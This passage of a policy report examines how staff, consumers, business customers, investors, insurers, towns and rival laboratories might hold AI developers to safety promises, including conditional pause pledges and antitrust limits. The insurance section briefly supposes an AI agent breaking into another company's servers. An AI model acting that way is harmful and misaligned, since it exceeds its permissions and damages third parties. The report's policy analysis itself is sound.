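Anthropic's listing could make it easier for employees to leave. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that most existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days before selling, though employees other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings immediately. From about mid-May 2027, an employee should be able to sell the shares she already owns, whatever her managers think of her. Staff at a private company usually have to wait for it to arrange a sale. OpenAI was planning one in June, according to Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion*. Shares that employees have yet to earn would still give them a reason to stay.

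Anthropic's staff also have a power they can use without resigning. Some hold special shares that carry votes on certain matters, mostly in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. Outside trustees choose most of Anthropic's directors through the Long-Term Benefit Trust. On thezvi's reading, the founders can overrule this trust if the employees support them. Employees who thought the founders were breaking a safety promise could refuse that support. This power matters only if the founders and the trustees are already in open conflict.

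Staff have this leverage only if the developer needs them. According to thezvi, Anthropic's main business plan is to have its AI systems do more of the work of building their successors. If that succeeds, a walkout by researchers will harm the company less each year.

### What the ChatGPT boycott cost OpenAI

Consumers can leave much more easily. QuitGPT, a campaign to cancel ChatGPT, was gaining support by early February 2026 as a political and ethical protest, according to Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral*. It grew quickly after OpenAI announced an agreement with the US Department of War on 28 February. Anthropic had refused to make such an agreement, so people who objected had an obvious alternative.

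The best independent figures come from Sensor Tower, a company that estimates how many people use apps. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reports that on Saturday 28 February, Americans deleted the ChatGPT app at almost four times the previous day's rate. Daily users in the United States fell 13 per cent that day and another 5 per cent on Sunday. Part of this was probably an ordinary weekend dip, since the number was only 2 per cent lower than a week earlier. Visits to the website fell more, by 17 per cent over the week. On Monday, the number of people using the app worldwide rose 3 per cent.

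Users kept deleting ChatGPT. Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026), which relays later Sensor Tower estimates, reports that uninstalls were 413 per cent higher in March than a year earlier and 132 per cent higher in April. However, ChatGPT had been growing, so more people had the app to delete.

QuitGPT claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken action, but this included people who had only shared a message or registered on the campaign's website, according to Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT*. The campaign later claimed 2.5 million signatures. Neither figure counts cancelled subscriptions. Even if every signatory had cancelled a $20-a-month subscription, OpenAI would have lost $600 million in annual revenue, or 2 per cent of the roughly $30 billion it was aiming for in 2026.

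A more realistic estimate is much lower. In *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, Alberto supposes that 10 million people leave, one in twenty of them paying subscribers. OpenAI would then lose $10 million a month. He puts the loss over a year at 0.33 per cent of the annual target, but it is 0.4 per cent. For OpenAI to lose even 5 per cent of the target, more than six million paying subscribers would have to leave and stay away for a year.

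OpenAI's revenue kept growing. Its annual rate was just over $20 billion in late 2025, and by October 2026 the company was telling investors that it had reached $50 billion, according to a source cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. Revenue might have grown faster without the boycott, but ordinary competition seems to have hurt the company more. ChatGPT's share of the American market for AI apps fell from 69 to 45 per cent in the year to January 2026, before the campaign began in earnest.

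A boycott can succeed without reducing sales much. The sociologist Brayden King has found that press coverage predicts whether a boycott wins concessions better than the number of participants does. By that measure QuitGPT did well, since newspapers around the world covered it. One-star reviews of ChatGPT also rose 775 per cent in a day, and Altman later called the Pentagon contract "opportunistic and sloppy". According to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, Anthropic has told investors that individual users often persuade their employers to buy its products. If OpenAI also gains business customers this way, it could lose some future ones when individuals cancel their subscriptions.

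### When OpenAI gave customers what they wanted

Customers won a concession from OpenAI in August 2025, after it replaced GPT-4o, a model that many people had become attached to, with GPT-5. Users complained that the new model behaved differently. Altman soon announced that GPT-4o would return for paying users, as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts, and in October he promised a new version with a similar personality.

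These customers wanted something for themselves, and OpenAI could provide it by switching an existing model back on, which it did only for people who paid. Outside safety testing would delay the next product and mostly benefit other people, so OpenAI has less to gain by agreeing when a customer demands it.

The victory did not last either. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o early in 2026, and its admirers organised again under the name Keep4o. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted the movement's posts by theme. The most common theme was how OpenAI had responded and whether users could still trust it, which accounted for 8,787 posts, or 15 per cent of those that could be classified. These users often discussed the company's conduct, but they had not prepared a way to penalise it if it went back on its decision to keep the model.

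### Five customers and a quarter of the revenue

Business customers are fewer and much larger. Anthropic's five biggest customers provided about 25 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and none provided more than 10 per cent, according to *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). The New Republic attributes about a fifth of revenue to two customers, widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft. If both reports cover the same period, those two must each have provided close to 10 per cent, and the other three about 5 per cent combined.

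A quarter of Anthropic's revenue over those nine months was about $8.3 billion, so five companies could withhold far more than millions of consumers could. They could also do it quickly, because many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and can stop spending at any time.

If Anthropic kept growing as it did in the third quarter, it could make up for losing its five largest customers in one more quarter. The Tech Portal gives its third-quarter revenue as $16.96 billion, 47 per cent more than in the second quarter. The increase was about $5.4 billion, while those five customers would have accounted for roughly $4.2 billion of the quarter's sales.

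If growth slowed, the same departures would do the developer serious financial harm. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and must pay $69.8 billion of that within a year. A developer that has already promised to pay for its computers saves very little when a customer leaves, so it loses almost all the revenue from that customer. This raises v, the value of each party that leaves in the earlier calculation about a broken promise, until the developer finds someone else to use the machines.

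The largest customers, however, may be the least likely to leave over a broken promise. They reportedly include SpaceX and Microsoft, which would both damage their own business by damaging Anthropic's. SpaceX is a rival, but it also has a contract to supply Anthropic with $120.5 billion of computing. Microsoft also sells Anthropic computing, and it bought shares in a private sale alongside the listing. A bank or hospital with no such ties would be freer to leave, but it would have to adapt its software to another model, and many others would have to join it to put much pressure on Anthropic.

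A boycott by large companies can also fail because small ones keep buying. In July 2020 more than 1,000 companies stopped advertising on Facebook to protest hate speech. Facebook had millions of other advertisers, and its revenue for that quarter still rose 22 per cent from the year before. Anthropic's sales are probably more concentrated, which gives its big customers more power than Facebook's had.

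### What a stock market listing gives investors

The people who bought Anthropic's shares got very little say in how it behaves, even though developers need so much money that investors seem powerful. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on 19 November, and another $26 billion from companies including Microsoft and Nvidia.

Anthropic's seven co-founders hold a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds another special share, which elects four of the seven directors. Google and Amazon each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic at the offer price, but thezvi notes that some of their shares carry no votes. Anthropic warned that voting shareholders may find it hard to replace directors and managers (Jarvis 2026, *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*).

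SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, gave its shareholders even less power. Fortune (2026) calculates that SpaceX's terms would give Elon Musk 79 per cent of the votes with 42 per cent of the shares. He can be removed only by a vote of the share class he controls. SpaceX told investors in its draft filing that it would be a "controlled company", which excuses it from some of the stock exchange's rules on independent oversight. According to To Vima, shareholders need at least $1 million of stock or 3 per cent of the company to force a vote on a proposal.

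SpaceX's shareholders will also find it hard to sue. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) explains that the company's bylaws send most disputes to a Texas business court, with private arbitration as a fallback. Shareholders generally cannot bring a class action in either venue. A small investor who believed that SpaceX had lied about AI safety would therefore have to pay for a case alone. Courts have not yet decided whether all of these terms are enforceable.

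Large pension funds objected to the terms of SpaceX's share sale before it took place. On 13 May the comptrollers of New York State and New York City, with the California public employees' fund CalPERS, criticised six of the terms in a letter, according to The Texas Lawbook. Bruce Herbert, another critic, told Sen, Kerber and McGee that the terms closed "the voting door, the courthouse door and the proposal door". SpaceX kept its main protections against shareholders and still raised $75 billion in June, the largest listing on record at the time. Plenty of other investors were willing to buy without the better terms the funds had asked for.

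Selling shares afterwards is a weak threat, because another investor buys them and the company loses no cash. A falling price can still hurt the developer, since it pays staff partly in shares and may want to sell more later. But Anthropic will not need to sell more soon. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the listing and private sale added about $107 billion. The total is more than three times what it must pay under its purchase commitments in the next year.

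Investors therefore have most influence before they hand over their money. OpenAI is still raising money. It secured about $11 billion in early November and may raise up to $20 billion in the current round, having originally sought at least $30 billion, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*. A fund with several billion dollars to invest could ask OpenAI to promise that an outside test will be completed before each release. OpenAI might agree if it could not easily get the money elsewhere, but otherwise the fund would miss the investment.

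A stock market listing gives investors and the public better information. Without Anthropic's filing, outsiders would know much less about its dependence on a few customers and its enormous computing bills. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report based on Politico, says Anthropic also told investors that it would keep testing models before release. If a company says this in a prospectus and then skips the tests, shareholders could claim that it misled them. Such a claim would be hard to win because the promise is broad and surrounded by warnings, but if a company made the same promise publicly without selling shares, nobody would have even this weak claim.

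OpenAI may value its remaining privacy. In June it said it wanted to do some things that were "likely easier as a private company", but did not say what they were. In September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026 so that the company could concentrate on safety. A charity appoints nearly all of OpenAI's board and has the final say on safety decisions. More than 50 nonprofits have asked the US securities regulator to make OpenAI disclose the risks of this unusual structure, according to CFi.CN's *OpenAI IPO治理风险巨大 投资者警惕非营利控制* (2026).

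That structure also protects OpenAI from shareholders who want it to move faster. Many investors would rather launch early than spend a month testing, and giving them more votes could make safety promises harder to keep. A pension fund that owns shares in hundreds of companies might prefer the tests, because an AI accident could damage all its other holdings, but it would still need a way to pressure the developer.

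### When insurance makes a company more careful

Insurers can charge a careless company more or refuse to cover it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when this reduces harm. But insurance can also make people less careful because somebody else will pay for the damage, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurance helps only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect.

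Insurance can help most where a company already has a reason to be too careless. One common reason is that a company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth 100 has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing an accident that does 1,000 of damage. A precaution costing 3 a year would halve that chance and prevent an average of 5 of damage a year, so it is worthwhile overall. But because the developer can lose only 100, the precaution saves it an average of just 0.5 a year, and it has no financial reason to pay for it.

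Now suppose the developer has insurance for the full 1,000. A fair premium is 10 without the precaution and 5 with it, so the developer saves 5 by spending 3. This works only if the insurer can check that the developer took the precaution. Otherwise the insurer has to charge the same premium either way, and the developer again saves nothing. An insurer can send inspectors, make cover depend on a safety standard, require the developer to pay the first part of any loss, or refuse a claim if the developer broke the terms.

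The developer also has to want the insurance. In this example, the premium and the precaution would cost it 8 a year, while its own expected loss without either is only 1, so it will probably decline. Trout reaches a similar conclusion about the AI industry more broadly, and argues that insurers will reduce catastrophic risk only if a law requires developers to buy suitable cover.

Trout's preferred law would lead to a single specialised insurer for the few largest developers, ideally a mutual, meaning one owned by its customers. A single insurer would have no reason to charge too little for a risk to win business, as competing insurers sometimes do. In a mutual, each developer would help pay for the others' accidents, so it would have a good reason to check on them. The law would also stop a developer from meeting the requirement through an insurer that it alone owned. But a mutual would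 still let developers jointly own the body that judged their safety, which would be little better than judging themselves unless each one really feared paying for its rivals' accidents. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer, though he says it did not fund the research.

Even a legal requirement to carry insurance might fail for the largest risks. Anthropic has warned that the insurance industry may lack expertise as well as capacity, in a passage quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Insurers normally cover many customers whose accidents happen separately, and use past losses to set prices. But there are only a few frontier developers, there is no data yet from AI catastrophes, and a single catastrophe could produce claims from many countries at once.

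Limited cover also gives a developer less reason to be careful. If the insurer in the example could pay out at most 200, the precaution would reduce its expected payments by only 1 a year, less than the precaution costs. Cover would have to reach 600 for the precaution to be worth its cost to the developer. The promise to pay would be worthless in a disaster that destroyed the insurer or killed most of its customers.

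Insurance looks most promising for accidents that are serious but small enough for an insurer to pay for, such as an AI agent breaking into another company's servers. At present, an insurer gains little influence by refusing this cover, because the developer can usually carry on without it. Refusal would matter more if hospitals and banks bought AI services only from insured developers. A few large customers could require this in their contracts without waiting for a new law, and the insurer would then do some of the work of checking developers for them.

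### Towns that refuse a data centre

Developers need data centres, and residents can object to the water, electricity and land these use. Residents usually have to persuade a local or national authority to refuse permission, so this form of pressure relies more on government than a boycott does. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, credits local activists with pauses in construction in the Netherlands and Chile. The Dutch pause in 2022 applied to very large new centres while the authorities worked out rules. In Chile, Google said in 2024 that it would reconsider its plans for a large centre because of concerns about water.

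Communities will organise against a project, but their opposition does not always stop it, so a call for a moratorium should not count as a blocked project. In October 2024, the Citizens Action Coalition in Indiana asked for a moratorium on the largest data centres. In Tennessee, Memphis Community Against Pollution has campaigned against xAI's expansion near neighbourhoods where residents already face high risks of cancer and asthma.

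A useful count of such cases would separate projects that an authority refused from those that a company delayed or moved, and would exclude those that failed because the company ran out of money or could not get enough electricity. It would also not treat a project's announced price as the developer's loss, because a developer blocked in one town may build the same centre in the next county and lose only six months.

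Newsbeast reports that Anthropic warned investors about increasingly organised opposition to data centres, which could make computing power harder to obtain. It added that its other sites might not make up for the loss of a large one. Companies list many unlikely risks in a prospectus, so this warning is weak evidence that protests have already slowed Anthropic down.

A town may lose less by refusing a data centre than the project's supporters claim. AI Now argues that companies often count temporary construction work in their job forecasts, and that tax breaks for data centres cost state and local governments billions of dollars. But neighbours mostly want clean air and affordable electricity, and a developer could provide both and still break its promise to test a model. The council may also have no power to consider anything except the building.

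### How the levers compare

The table ranks each kind of withdrawal by speed, by how much those who withdraw lose, and by how many parties it needs. A rank of 1 means that it is the fastest, that those who withdraw lose the least, or that it needs the fewest parties. The rankings are rough judgements. Only the staff threat and the consumer boycott have been tried against an AI developer in any serious way, and nobody used either to enforce a promise about outside testing.

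| Who withdraws | Speed | Cost to them | Parties needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 1: days | 6: pay and unearned shares, unless another employer will take them | 5: most of the workforce, or a team that is hard to replace |
| Large business customers | 2: weeks | 5: adapting software, and for some, damage to their own investments | 2: about five at Anthropic |
| Consumers | 3: days for bad publicity, months for lost revenue | 1: very little, if another chatbot is as good | 6: over six million subscribers to cost OpenAI 5 per cent of its 2026 target |
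| Investors | 4: the next time the developer needs money | 4: a profitable investment | 4: enough funds to leave the developer short |
| Insurers | 5: when a policy comes up for renewal | 3: lost premiums | 3: every insurer willing to offer cover, plus a customer or law that requires it |
| Local communities | 6: months or years | 2: some jobs and tax revenue | 1: one authority for each site, but many to limit total computing power |

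## Pledges among rival developers and the limits set by competition law

Rival laboratories can affect a leading developer in ways that its staff, customers and investors cannot. Rivals understand its work and compete for its engineers, and much of its hurry comes from fear that one of them will overtake it. But they also benefit from its setbacks, and an agreement between competitors can be illegal even if its purpose is safety.

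### What a smaller laboratory can do to a leader

A smaller laboratory can give the leader one less reason to hurry by refusing to race, but only if the leader was worried about that laboratory. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model from the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which two developers race. The outcome depends on how far apart they are, how much the winner gains, how harmful it would be to lose control of AI, and how sure they are that there is a prize at all. In one version, both would rather pause but each fears that the other won't, so a believable promise from the smaller laboratory would help. In another, the leader pauses and the trailing developer sprints to catch up, so the smaller laboratory has no wish to make that promise.

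Laboratories can also test each other's models. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's already released models and published the results. A rival has expertise and computing power that few campaigners can match. But these tests came too late to delay a launch, and each company knew the other was testing its models too, which could have made both more lenient.

A third option is to publish an open model, which anyone can download and run. If it is nearly as good as the leader's, a hospital that objects to the leader's conduct can switch to it, so the hospital's threat to leave becomes more believable. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an opinion article hostile to Anthropic's chief executive, suggests that open models may be the greatest long-term competitive threat to Anthropic and OpenAI. But the publisher cannot recall an open model,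 and users can remove its safeguards. A leader that sees its advantage shrinking may also test less and release sooner.

Competition for staff offers a gentler form of pressure. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He says other companies almost always become more interested in a practice after a few candidates mention it. Zvi likes the idea but suspects that some candidates praise a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic. Amodei gives no figures, so it is hard to know how much this has changed companies' conduct.

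All these actions can benefit the smaller laboratory as well as the public. A pause gives it time to catch up, a rival's bad test result may win it customers, and an open model pushes down the leader's prices. Customers should probably repeat a test before acting on its result, although a selfish motive does not make the result wrong.

### Anthropic's promise to pause alone

Anthropic once promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its rivals were doing. In February 2026, it removed this promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

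The new condition concerns Anthropic's lead, so its rivals cannot trigger the pause by promising to pause too. If a competitor is close behind, both companies may continue developing even though both would prefer to stop.

Anthropic has still delayed some work on its own. At the end of November, Amodei wrote that the company had postponed pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, by at least six weeks to make its next model safer and more secure. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a critical blog post, quotes the announcement. OpenAI also paused some of its training after the attack on Hugging Face, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. Developers evidently can slow down alone for a few weeks, especially after a frightening incident, but a longer pause would be much harder for them.

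### A pledge that binds only when everyone signs

A conditional pledge is a promise that takes effect only if other named parties make it too. Suppose four laboratories are deciding whether to pause training for six months. If nobody pauses, each gets 0. A laboratory that pauses alone loses 5, because its rivals take its customers and engineers. If all four pause, each gains 3 from the lower risk of a disaster. If three pause and the fourth carries on, each of the three loses 2 and the fourth gains 7.

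The first laboratory to sign an ordinary pledge risks that the others won't follow. If it thinks that either all of them will follow, for a gain of 3, or none will, for a loss of 5, it should sign only if it sees at least a 62.5 per cent chance that they all will. At that probability, its expected gain (0.625 × 3) equals its expected loss (0.375 × 5).

A pledge that binds only when all four developers have signed removes the risk of signing first, because the pause never starts if anyone refuses. The table compares this with an ordinary pledge and with one that takes effect after three signatures.

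| Type of pledge | One signs | Three sign | All four sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Signatory −5 | Signatories −2, outsider 7 | 3 each |
| Binds when all four sign | 0 each | 0 each | 3 each |
| Binds when three sign | 0 each | Signatories −2, outsider 7 | 3 each |

The condition also gives the last laboratory to decide a reason to sign. Under an ordinary pledge, it gets 7 by staying out and only 3 by joining. If the pledge takes effect only if all four sign, staying out cancels the pause and leaves it with 0.

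Once the pause begins, however, a laboratory that secretly continues training gets 7 instead of 3, a gain of 4. If the others have a 0.4 chance of catching it, the penalty must be at least 10 to offset that gain, since 0.4 × 10 = 4. A conditional pledge therefore makes it safe to sign but does not deter laboratories from breaking the promise.

The other laboratories could punish a cheat by ending the pledge. If they had all expected to renew their pause every six months, each renewal would have been worth 3 to the cheat. It would lose 12 over four renewals, which is enough to deter it, but only 9 over three, which is not (ignoring the lower value of later gains). The threat is therefore weakest for a short pause. Ending the pledge also hurts the laboratories that kept their word, because each of them loses 3 per renewal too. They may prefer to overlook one breach, and a laboratory that expects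 them to do so has little reason to keep its pledge.

Better detection reduces the penalty the laboratories need. At a 0.8 chance of discovery, a penalty of 5 is enough. But a limit on training is hard to check from outside. The New Indian Express points out that the 1963 nuclear test ban left out underground explosions because other countries could not detect them from a distance. It also notes that a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Embedded evaluators at all four laboratories could improve the odds of detection, provided each company gave them access to its training records and let them report a breach to the others.

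### When one laboratory never signs

The fourth laboratory might refuse even the safest pledge. Its managers may believe they are about to win the race, or they may not think the danger is real. A pledge that needs every signature then never takes effect, so nobody pauses. The three laboratories that signed lose nothing by having done so.

The laboratories could instead agree to go ahead with three signatures. In the example, each of the three would lose 2, so this would be unwise. If the fourth laboratory were too far behind to take much business from them, the three might gain 1 each, and it would make sense to proceed without it. A lower threshold makes it harder for one laboratory to block the pledge, but it also gives every laboratory more reason to hold out, because whichever one stays outside may do better than those that pause.

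In November 2026, six governments and ten AI companies backed the "Paris call for AI safety and security", according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere signed, but Google and Meta did not. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems when things go wrong. They probably give up much less by keeping these promises than they would by pausing, so they could sign without waiting for Google. It is still unclear how anyone will enforce the promises.

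### What has come of Amodei's pacing proposal

The most prominent proposal for a joint slowdown came from Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026. He argued that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that safety work was not keeping up. He did not ask for a moratorium. Holland & Knight describe a plan with three steps:

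1. Each frontier developer takes in embedded evaluators.
2. Developers in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and on limits to development.
3. Governments try to extend the limits to undemocratic countries, with inspections to check that everyone complies.

The second step could be a checkpoint. For example, if a model could break into software on its own at a certain rate, its developer would have to pass agreed safety checks before going further. Amodei also suggested limits on computing power for training, on the structure of training runs, and on the use of AI to improve AI. A checkpoint ties the delay to a particular danger, and an evaluator could repeat the test that triggers it. A general limit on pace would slow even a developer whose model had passed every test, and the laboratories would have to agree on how to measure progress.

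Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours. But Altman's specific promise concerned evaluators, and Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Neither had fully endorsed the plan, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes, and neither had said what he would give up if the others did the same.

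The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that three of the companies began talks before the essay appeared. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, confirmed on 15 September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The talks seemed to be about cooperation on safety rather than a slowdown, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, which relays a Bloomberg report.

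By late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a "Standards Authority for Frontier AI". It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The companies had first wanted the federal government to oversee it. They went ahead alone after a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration, and they hoped to launch the body by early 2027.

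Nearly three months after the essay, the laboratories have announced no joint limit on pace. The White House accord of 29 September secured promises from Google and Meta as well as Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX, which suggests that a government can recruit companies that stay out of other agreements. At a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and put minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These measures do not require a slowdown, though they might help someone verify one later.

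Amodei now puts more emphasis on legislation. In September he argued that regulation was the most effective way to set a pace because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". In a second essay at the end of November he called for a legal "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. Needing a law to bind laboratories that never sign a pledge would mean that the laboratories had failed to solve that problem themselves.

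### Two industries that inspected themselves

The planned Standards Authority would be a form of peer regulation, in which competitors set standards and check each other's compliance. Its value will depend on what happens to a member that fails to comply.

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO, after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. It sends experienced staff, including people from other companies, to inspect each plant and tell its managers what to improve. The operators have strong reasons to follow its advice. Their insurers take INPO's work into account, and a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, can order a plant to close. Each operator also knows that an accident at another company's plant could turn the public against its own.

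The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme began in the 1980s with similar aims, after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Member companies promised to follow shared principles on health, safety and the environment. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies and found that membership did not speed up environmental improvement. They thought the programme's lack of penalties mattered, since a polluting company could join, enjoy the better reputation and change little.

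Comparing two industries cannot prove that penalties made the difference. The government tightened nuclear regulation after Three Mile Island, so INPO was not solely responsible for making plants safer. Nuclear operators also mostly served separate areas and had few trade secrets to hide from their inspectors. AI laboratories are more like chemical companies in this respect, because they compete for the same customers and guard their designs closely. But they share the nuclear operators' fear that one company's accident will harm the whole industry, as the reaction to the Hugging Face attack showed.

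As currently planned, the Standards Authority looks closer to Responsible Care than to FINRA, which the companies want to copy. FINRA works under a federal regulator and can expel stockbrokers from the business, but the AI companies have not said what powers their body would have, and they now intend to launch it without government oversight. Large customers could add some pressure to comply by buying only from members in good standing, and insurers could charge members less. Without such incentives, a laboratory that failed an inspection might suffer only a loss of reputation among its peers.

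### What competition law allows

The main American law on agreements between competitors is section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually apply the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits of an agreement against the harm it does to competition. But some agreements, such as price fixing and those whose only purpose is to reduce output, are illegal "per se", meaning that courts condemn them without this weighing.

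Pledges on safety standards are the easiest to defend under competition law. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice said that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks without breaking competition law, as long as they left out matters such as prices, customers and business plans. Mondaq suggests that laboratories could similarly exchange reports of incidents, model weaknesses and defences. A shared minimum test goes further than exchanging information because it can affect which products reach the market. A court would probably ask whether the test served its stated purpose and whether the companies had designed it to favour themselves.

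A safety standard can also reduce competition by discouraging anyone from exceeding it. According to the French technology site Clubic, the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion because they had cooperated on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. Laboratories should therefore agree on a minimum standard and leave each member free to exceed it.

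Agreements on release timing are riskier. If the four laboratories agreed not to release any model before 1 June, a customer could reasonably complain that they had arranged to withhold products from the market. The laboratories would have a better defence if each had to complete the same thirty-day test before a launch but could start it whenever it liked. Under the doctrine of ancillary restraints, a court may accept a restriction that is reasonably necessary to a legitimate joint project. The thirty-day delay would be part of the test, but the laboratories would struggle to defend another thirty days added for convenience.

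An agreement on the pace of development is the pledge most exposed to antitrust challenge. A shared cap on training would directly limit how quickly competitors improve their products, which a court could treat as a limit on output. Holland & Knight warn that a safety argument is unlikely to save an agreement once a court has classed it as per se illegal. They think a promise to "collectively slow capability development" would look much worse than joint safety research by companies that set their own timetables.

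Lawyers disagree about whether such an agreement reduces output. John Bergmayer of the campaign group Public Knowledge told Clubic that the laboratories have put themselves in a difficult position by talking about slowing down, because competition economists look first at whether an agreement cuts production. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output and that the ancillary restraints doctrine protects agreements that do so. His argument is easier to accept for a checkpoint than for a general speed limit. A company could show a judge which dangerous ability triggered the checkpoint, but the benefit of a general speed limit would be much harder to demonstrate.

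A penalty could increase the legal risk, because competitors who fine one another for developing products too quickly would look very much like a cartel. Yet in the worked example, a penalty of 10 was needed to stop secret training. The laboratories may therefore face little legal risk from a weak agreement but serious risk from one strong enough to work.

Even an investigation that found nothing could be expensive. Clubic notes that inquiries into this kind of conduct have no strict deadlines, can last for years, and can involve demands for millions of pages of documents. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) raised the legal problem in June, before the attack on Hugging Face but after Anthropic had floated the idea of a coordinated pause with compliance that outsiders could verify.

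The same law may affect customers who organise a boycott. In a 1990 case that Holland & Knight cite, the Supreme Court ruled against a group of trial lawyers who had jointly refused court-appointed work until they received higher fees. Competing banks that suspended their contracts until a developer finished its safety tests would have a better defence, since they would not be trying to raise their own prices. They would still need legal advice before agreeing to suspend them together.

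### What officials have said

Competition officials were skeptical of special treatment for AI companies. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said in September that he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. He compared combining regulation with an exemption to "moat-digging", meaning that established companies would use it to keep challengers out. His predecessor, Lina Khan, argued that existing laws already deal with dangerous products.

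Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law left room for safety cooperation and said that any frontier laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting". The department is reportedly considering new guidance. A company can also ask the department whether it would act against a proposed agreement, a procedure known as business review.

Such guidance would be useful because the Biden administration withdrew the general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. The agencies asked for views on a replacement in February 2026 and stopped taking comments in May, but they had issued nothing by the time *The “Safety” Cartel* (aicentral) appeared. New guidelines would describe only what the agencies intend to do, so private plaintiffs could still sue, as the AI users behind the proposed class action in California have already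 done.

Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, said that AI companies "do not need to coordinate in order to deliver safe and secure products". He is right that each company can lawfully slow down by itself, but in the worked example a laboratory that pauses alone loses 5. Roger Alford, another former official of the division, told Clubic that the laboratories want an exemption because they do not want to slow down while their rivals continue at full speed.

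### The exemption in the defence bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to take their data. As described, the exemption would help laboratories warn each other after an incident like the July attack, but would not let them agree on release dates or a speed limit.

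The companies differ over whether they need a waiver from competition law. Lehane said that OpenAI could work with its rivals on safety without one, while Amodei asked for one so that laboratories could discuss joint limits on pace. These positions may be compatible, because Lehane was talking about a less risky kind of cooperation. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported on 7 October that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

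The senators tried to pass their narrower version as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that they had secured a place for it earlier in the year. Bloomberg's source also said that the text was in the bill. Congress had still not settled the final version in late November, when members were arguing over whether to add limits on chip exports (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The exemption is not yet law, and it is uncertain whether it will survive the negotiations. If it fails, its supporters will have to start again in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers.

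### Whether a pact would shut out small firms

Critics of the exemption worry that the largest companies would use safety as an excuse to protect themselves. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called it a pretext for a cartel. Some smaller technology companies have also questioned whether an exemption would strengthen the largest ones, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

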